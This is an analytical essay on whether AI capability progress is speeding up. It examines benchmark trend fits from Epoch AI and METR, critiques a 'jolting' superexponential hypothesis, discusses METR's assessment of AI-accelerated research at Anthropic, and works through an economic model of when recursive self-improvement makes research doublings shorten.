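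In the ECI, the apparent speedup from reasoning models depends on where the trend line for non-reasoning models starts. Epoch AI starts that line with GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Starting the line with Claude 3 Opus raises its slope from 6 to 11 points a year. Reasoning models then improved 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, rather than 2.2 times.

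The slow early years may still be real. An older set of Epoch AI's scores puts GPT-3.5 at 118.6 in March 2022, which implies a gain of about 4 points a year until Claude 3 Opus, though GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain. If the slow years are real, reasoning can't fully explain the speed-up, because much of it happened among models without reasoning and it began months before the first reasoning models came out.

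This sensitivity comes from having so few points. The line for non-reasoning models is fitted to ten models and the line for reasoning models to thirteen. GPT-4's score has a 90 percent range of 120.8 to 130.1. Moving it from the bottom of that range to the top, with everything else unchanged, changes the slope from about 9 points a year to about 5.

With few data points, random errors can also produce a bend. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress to test how well their method detects a speed-up. It usually flagged a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also flagged a speed-up 38 percent of the time on average when the pace never changed, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real speed-up, a flag would raise a 50 percent chance of one to only 72 percent. On the real data, the method found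 a pace 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just below the twofold increase needed for a flag.

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible dates for a bend in a line through 17 record-setting models. The best fit was April 8, 2024, but the uncertainty was wide. The 90 percent range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The bent line scored better than the straight one in 80 to 90 percent of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised its extra flexibility. This is decent evidence of some change, though allowing the line to bend on any of 5,000 dates gives it many chances to fit noise.

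More frequent releases can also make progress seem faster than it is. Suppose the ability of AI companies' internal models rises by 1 point a month. If the companies switch from releasing a model every six months to releasing one every month, the best public model goes from being three months out of date on average to half a month. The average public score then rises by 14.5 points from one year to the next instead of 12, so progress seems to speed up by a fifth although research is no faster.

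In its April study, Epoch AI drew straight lines between record-setting models and weighted every day equally, so that a busy month didn't count for more than a quiet one. The study's main conclusions held under this method.

A line fitted to record-setting models can also fail to show a slowdown. Claude Fable 5 set a record in Epoch AI's data in June 2026, and no other model broke it before September 1. By then the trend line had risen almost 3 points above Fable 5's score, but its slope hadn't changed, because without a new record there were no new data points to fit. Three months without a record is too short to be strong evidence of a slowdown. A longer gap would be stronger evidence, but the fit still wouldn't reflect it until the next record.

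### Scores near 0 and 100 percent

A test that is very hard at first can also create a false speed-up. If a model starts with a 1 percent chance of answering correctly and its odds triple every year, its score rises from 1 percent to 3, 8, 21 and then 45 percent over four years. The yearly gains grow from 2 points to 24, though the odds improve by the same factor every year.

Converting scores to odds fixes this, but near either end of the scale, one lucky guess can then look like a big advance. On a test with 100 questions, going from 98 right answers to 99 roughly doubles the odds, from 49:1 to 99:1, while going from 50 to 51 raises them by only 4 percent.

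For this reason, Epoch AI now includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent. But Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest tests are, because few models have done well on them yet.

Since models soon outgrow each test, any record that covers several years has to join old tests to new ones.

### Did the new tests bend the line?

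Gregory Lewis, who argues that AI ability has no good y-axis, suspects that these joins between tests caused at least part of the bend in 2024. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year. Each unit doubles a model's odds of success on an old test and quadruples them on a newer, sharper one. Anyone who treats the two tests as equally sharp will think progress has doubled in speed when models move to the new test.

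METR's time horizons could have this problem because METR fits a single curve to all of a model's results. Its tasks include a group of very short ones and a group of longer ones, and Lewis expects the longer ones to separate models more sharply. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 percent, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 12 to 36 percent.

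The ECI should be less vulnerable to a changed test because it estimates each test's sharpness, but these estimates can be wrong. Lewis finds that tests published since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as sharp as older ones. Without a setting that holds the estimates down, they are about twice as sharp. If the second figure is closer to the truth, the index overstates progress on newer tests by about a third relative to older ones. That would explain only part of a near-doubling of the pace.

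The newer tests also cover different skills. Many that appeared in 2024 were about maths, coding and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models. If the ECI now gives these skills more weight, a model that is good at them will score higher even if it is no better at anything else.

The lack of a bend on WeirdML fits both explanations. Lewis wouldn't expect one because WeirdML is a single test that separates models gradually, and Epoch AI wouldn't expect one because companies haven't trained for its conditions. The faster progress of non-reasoning models from early 2024 fits Lewis's account better than an account based on reasoning alone, but other improvements in training could also explain it.

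The strongest evidence for a real change is the gap between reasoning models and others released at almost the same time. Epoch AI's scores put DeepSeek-V3 at 133.1 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, at 139.7 less than a month later. This 6.6-point gap is about as much as non-reasoning models gained in a year on Epoch AI's trend line. The choice of tests may explain part of the gap, but reasoning models clearly got much better at the problems in those tests.

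Reasoning models could have caused the bend even though it appears to predate them. The 90 percent range for its date ends in August 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September. But the analysis required the lines before and after the bend to meet, so a sudden jump in September would make the bend appear earlier. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, extended backward, cross in February 2024.

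In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian assume that a gain in ability raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. Their estimates of ability almost matched METR's, but this doesn't answer Lewis, who doubts that assumption.

A better analysis would show whether the bend in METR's trend remains when short and long tasks are allowed to differ in sharpness. Researchers could also recalculate the ECI from tests that are about equally sharp, or from tests that existed before 2024. The older tests would work only if the newest models haven't already mastered them.

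Repeating the April study on the current ECI would be a useful first step. According to Epoch AI's publication list, *Our latest work*, the index moved to a new statistical method in a report of November 4, 2026. This method estimates from the data how much tests differ in sharpness, so it might reduce the error that Lewis suspects.

The two explanations also make different predictions for other fields. Lewis's account predicts a bend in fields where answers are hard to check but the tests have become sharper, while Epoch AI's predicts little or none there. The predictions are reversed for fields where answers are easy to check and everyone has used the same test throughout.

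### The jolting hypothesis

Some claims of acceleration use a test that ordinary exponential growth would pass. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes that AI ability may be growing superexponentially, which it defines as growth with a positive third derivative, which it calls a jolt. The first derivative is the pace of gains, the second is how fast that pace is rising, and the third is how fast the second is rising.

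Every exponential curve has a positive jolt. If C = e^(kt), where k is the growth rate, each derivative multiplies the curve by k once more, so

C‴ = k³ × C

which is positive whenever k is. By this definition, a savings account that earns 2 percent a year grows superexponentially.

A quantity can have a positive third derivative even when each doubling takes longer than the last. If it grows as the cube of elapsed time, each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the one before, but its third derivative is always 6. The third derivative is also positive for any other power law with a power above 2, which covers all growth in which doubling times lengthen by a constant factor below 1.41.

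Orban offers two ways to measure the size of a jolt:

J = C‴ / C

J_N = (C‴ × C) / (C′ × C″)

The first does not solve the problem, since it equals k³ for an exponential curve and is still positive. The second is more useful.

| Curve | Third derivative | J_N | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| t² | zero | 0 | get longer |
| t³ | positive | 1/3 | get longer |
| e^(kt) | positive | 1 | stay the same |
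| 1/(T − t) | positive | 3 | get shorter |

On these four curves, J_N is above 1 only if the doublings are getting shorter. Orban uses J_N to compare the strength of jolts and does not suggest 1 as a dividing line. Using 1 that way would sometimes fail. For the curve e^t + e^(−t), J_N is always exactly 1, although the doublings get shorter from t = 0 on.

A simpler test always works. The growth rate, C′/C, rises exactly when C × C″ is larger than (C′)². This test needs no derivative higher than the second, which helps because each further derivative magnifies the noise. If the scores come at regular intervals and have independent random errors, those errors become about 2.4 times as large in the second differences and 4.5 times as large in the third.

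Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative does not guarantee shorter doublings. But Orban then argues that the growth rate rises and doubling times shrink in a jolting system, which requires the stricter condition.

The proposed detector checks whether the third derivative is positive and also measures the shape, relative height and duration of peaks. In simulations it found 85 to 95 percent of jolts and raised false alarms 5 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the noise. The simulated data included exponential curves, but the results don't give a separate false-alarm rate for them. If the detector rejects exponential curves, it is using a stricter definition of a jolt than the paper's. Orban had no suitable real data and did not test the detector on any.

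Benchmark scores would add another difficulty, because the third derivative of a logistic curve is positive both below 21 percent of the ceiling and above 79 percent, where gains are already shrinking. Orban plans to leave out scores from saturated tests, but a test at 80 percent may not look saturated.

Soon after the paper's release, Orban announced that METR had confirmed the hypothesis, because the doubling time had dropped from seven months to four. A shorter doubling time would support the hypothesis, but these two figures came from different tests. Seven months was the trend on METR's own tasks, while four months was the median for nine other benchmarks, whose doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. METR also noted that o3 and other new models were above the old trend on its own tasks. This was better evidence of a speed-up, but it did not show that doubling times would keep getting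 shorter.

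## Is AI speeding up AI research, and must doublings shorten for gains to grow?

AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, whose models have improved almost twice as fast on an internal index since October 2025 as they did before. This faster improvement means shorter doublings, but gains can grow without them. If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, yearly gains in software could keep growing even while each doubling took longer than the last.

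### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their findings on November 5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, and staff surveys, and they held about 15 interviews.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

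The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Without the newest models, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

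The public evidence for AI's role in the speed-up is fairly thin. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the speed-up started at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic reports that by August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

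METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can therefore check the 1.9 only roughly and must take the 80 percent on trust.

### How much less would growing gains have required?

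A steeper line on Anthropic's index means that the time horizon doubles faster, as it does on Epoch AI's index. If a company's models gain 8 points a year and the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, the horizon doubles every 7.5 months. At 1.9 times that pace, it doubles about every 4 months.

The yearly gain in hours could have kept growing even if the index had slowed to less than half its old pace. At 8 points a year, a one-hour horizon grows to about three hours in a year, a gain of two hours. Gaining more than two hours the next year takes only about 3.7 more points. METR's finding is a much stronger claim than growing gains in hours, so it needs stronger evidence.

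### Catching up, one large model or more computing?

Part of Anthropic's speed-up may have been catching up with other companies. The speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of with Anthropic's own earlier ones. A company that was nine months behind the leaders and caught up within a year would have made 21 months of progress in 12, even if the leaders never sped up. METR accepts this possibility, but says Anthropic's models may also have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. It adds that Anthropic's pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

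Epoch AI's scores for public models partly fit this explanation, because the record score rose by about 15 points a year both before and after August 2025. But Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, so its developer was no longer behind its public rivals, and catching up with them cannot explain the gains of the stronger internal models that followed. Rodriguez also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found.

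The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different objection, that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times. This is below METR's 95 percent interval, but the interval covers only noise around a chosen trend line, not the choice of line. Almost every version of METR's analysis gave about a twofold speed-up. Ord's figure is still within the wider range that METR considers plausible, and even a 1.4-fold speed-up would shorten doublings.

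Other critics think rising spending explains much of the progress. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, sceptics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind complained about a lack of rigour or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing faster than its models' capabilities.

METR's finding on training compute partly answers this. Steady growth in training compute helps produce steady doublings, so it can't explain why they got shorter. But AI companies also need computing power for experiments and for running the AI models that help with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If a company speeds up by running many more copies of its model, people can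 correctly credit either the AI or the extra chips. The distinction matters because chips cost money and take time to build, while better software can spread to existing chips at once.

### A model of research that improves itself

Economists study this feedback with a model that Charles Jones developed for innovation in general. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to reach a given ability. If S doubles, half as much computing is enough. Let E be research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI researchers. The growth rate of software is

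g = a × E^λ × S^(−β)

where a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort means twice the growth rate, and if λ is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once S has doubled.

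The ratio r = λ/β is the *return to research*. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows r times as fast. For example, if r is 1 and effort doubles every year, software also doubles every year. In the past, people supplied nearly all of this effort, and companies had to keep hiring and buying chips to keep it growing.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort doubles too. In the simplest version of the model, E is therefore proportional to S. Choosing units so that E equals S gives

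g = a × S^(λ − β)

As S rises, the growth rate increases and doublings get shorter only if λ is larger than β, in other words if r is above 1.

### The lower threshold for growing gains

Gains have a lower threshold, which follows from the same equation. It is a derivation from the model and not a finding of Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether the growth rate rises. The pace of gains is the growth rate times the level:

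pace = g × S = a × S^(1 + λ − β)

The pace rises with S, and so gains grow, whenever β is below 1 + λ. If λ is 1, β must be below 2, which means r must be above one half. If λ is one half, r only has to be above one third.

The table assumes that λ is 1.

| β | r | Each doubling takes | Software grows as | Absolute gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 times as long as the last | a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date | grow |
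| 1 | 1 | as long as the last | an exponential curve | grow |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.41 times as long | time squared | grow |
| 2 | 0.5 | twice as long | a straight line | stay level |
| 3 | 0.33 | 4 times as long | the square root of time | shrink |

When β is 1.5, the pace of gains is a × √S. If S starts at 1 and a is 1 per year, then after t years S = (1 + t/2)².

| Year | Software level | Gain over the year | Growth rate at year end |
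|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 100% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.75 | 50% |
| 3 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 40% |
| 4 | 9 | 2.75 | 33% |

Each yearly gain is 0.5 larger than the last, while the growth rate falls by two thirds in four years. The first doubling takes about 10 months, the second 14 and the third 20. If r were 1 and the start were the same, software would have improved 55-fold by year 4 instead of 9-fold.

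An "intelligence explosion" requires the higher threshold, because doublings have to get shorter under either common meaning of the term. Cunningham and colleagues use it for AI capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, and others use it more loosely for very fast progress that keeps accelerating. If r stayed at 1.25 and the first doubling took six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. In practice, r would not stay that high for that long. Software that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, for instance, can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI may cause "growth spurts", in which doublings shorten for a while until some part of the work that AI can't improve slows the rest.

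The constant a doesn't appear in either threshold, so better tools or organisation can make research faster without making the feedback stronger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a related model. It also finds that when improvements spread between companies, the feedback can sustain itself across the field even if it is too weak to do so at any one company.

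### How large is the return to research?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort. They assume both have tripled each year, which gives an r of 1, exactly the threshold above which doublings get shorter. But they also list quite different estimates of software progress. The last two columns below are calculated from those estimates and depend on how fast effort grew.

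| Estimate of software progress | Improvement per year | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Early training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| Early training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 1.81 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 3.32 |

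Staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the column for tripled effort is probably more accurate. In that column, r is above 1 for two of the five estimates, exactly 1 for a third, and above one half for all but the lowest. The case for growing gains in software is therefore stronger than the case for shorter doublings.

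Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more confident that r is above 1. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software has doubled about every six months, and conclude that it has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it. But they measure effort by the number of human researchers. If experiments also need a growing amount of computing power, effort has grown faster, and r is lower, than they estimate. They consider this problem and think more efficient experiments could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

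### What if AI does only part of the research?

The rule that doublings shorten when r is above 1 assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software, but AI does not yet do enough of the research for effort to rise that fast. The *strength of the feedback* is r multiplied by the number of doublings of effort that one doubling of software brings. Without growth in staff or chips, doublings shorten only if this product is above 1.

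Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to estimate how much AI raises research effort. They find that a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so each point must raise effort by about 15 percent for effort to double as well. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. AI had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when its effect on productivity was probably close to zero, so the reported increase is about 9 percent per point. That is below the required 15 percent, even though the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

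At 9 percent per point and an r of 1, the feedback strength is about 0.56, so doublings would get longer if staff and chips stopped growing. But if λ and β are both 1, software gains would keep growing, because their pace would be proportional to S^0.56. Each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, well below the limit of 2.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That would put its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, if he measures it in the same way. Even feedback this weak would make gains grow when λ and β are 1, because software would grow linearly without feedback, and any feedback would make that growth accelerate. But if β is much higher than λ, weak feedback is not enough.

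All these estimates use data from before METR's assessment, and the strength of the feedback is probably rising. The productivity Anthropic's staff reported with the newest internal model was twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If accurate, this doubling would exceed the 15 percent threshold if the two models were less than about 5 points apart. But the figures come from informal polls and cover only people's own work, which is one part of research effort.

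### What METR's findings change

Feedback can double the pace of software growth without being strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose that growth in staff and chips alone would produce one unit of software growth a year, and that the feedback has a strength of one half. The first unit leads to another half, which leads to a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. Software then grows twice as fast as it would without feedback, but at a steady rate, and its growth would slow if staff and chips stopped growing.

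The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of feedback strength from METR's result. Training compute did not grow faster, so software progress must have sped up by more than the index did. If compute and software each used to contribute half of the progress, software growth must have risen 2.8-fold to raise the total 1.9-fold. If AI feedback caused all of that increase, and growth has settled at its new rate, the feedback strength is about 0.64. With a threefold speed-up of the index, it would be 0.8.

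But growth may not have settled. A company whose feedback had just passed a strength of 1 would also pass through doubled speed on its way to higher speeds. METR says the speed-up may still be increasing, and it found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Researchers would have to check whether growth keeps speeding up while the growth of staff and chips does not to find out whether the feedback sustains itself.

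Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people drew from the assessment. He now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, because it is already better at the work and improving faster than he had thought. But he changed his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

Davidson divides the feedback into three steps. The first, from better AI to more research labour, now looks much stronger to him. The second is from more labour to more total effort, where a shortage of computing for experiments could hold research back. The doubled pace counts against the view that this shortage already prevents any large speed-up, but the shortage could still become serious later. He thinks the third step, from effort to better AI, is a little stronger than he had believed. Overall, he writes, it "still could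 go either way".

He also argues that anyone who accepts the speed-up but doubts AI's role in it must conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected. That is true if the speed-up lasts, but if Anthropic was mostly catching up, or if one large training run caused a jump, none of the three steps has to be stronger.

Davidson adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and that society could not cope with that pace. Growth can therefore be dangerously fast even when r is below 1, the threshold above which the growth rate keeps rising.

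### From better software to better AI

Yearly gains in S can grow while gains in ability shrink. Each doubling of software adds about the same number of ECI points, so the yearly gain in points grows only if each doubling takes less time than the last. In the example with a β of 1.5, the yearly gain in software rises from 1.25 to 2.75, but the gain on the index falls from 5.3 points in the first year to 3.7, 2.9 and 2.4 over the next three years. The yearly gain in time horizon, measured in hours, would still grow, because the horizon doubles with roughly every 4.5 points, as software does, and so rises about in proportion to S.

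Better software may also stop making AI more capable if hardware stays fixed. Some methods save a lot of compute in training a very large model but hardly any in training a small one. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which software helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. S could then keep rising by more each year even after AI had stopped becoming more capable.

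Or the gains may be limited to some kinds of work. AI research requires skill at tasks such as making code run faster, where a computer can check the result, and AI systems can improve at these without getting much better at anything else. Anthropic's index mostly covers such tasks, and METR warns that it may overstate progress on work that is harder to specify. The index could also understate progress. METR notes that AI's scores on maths tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.
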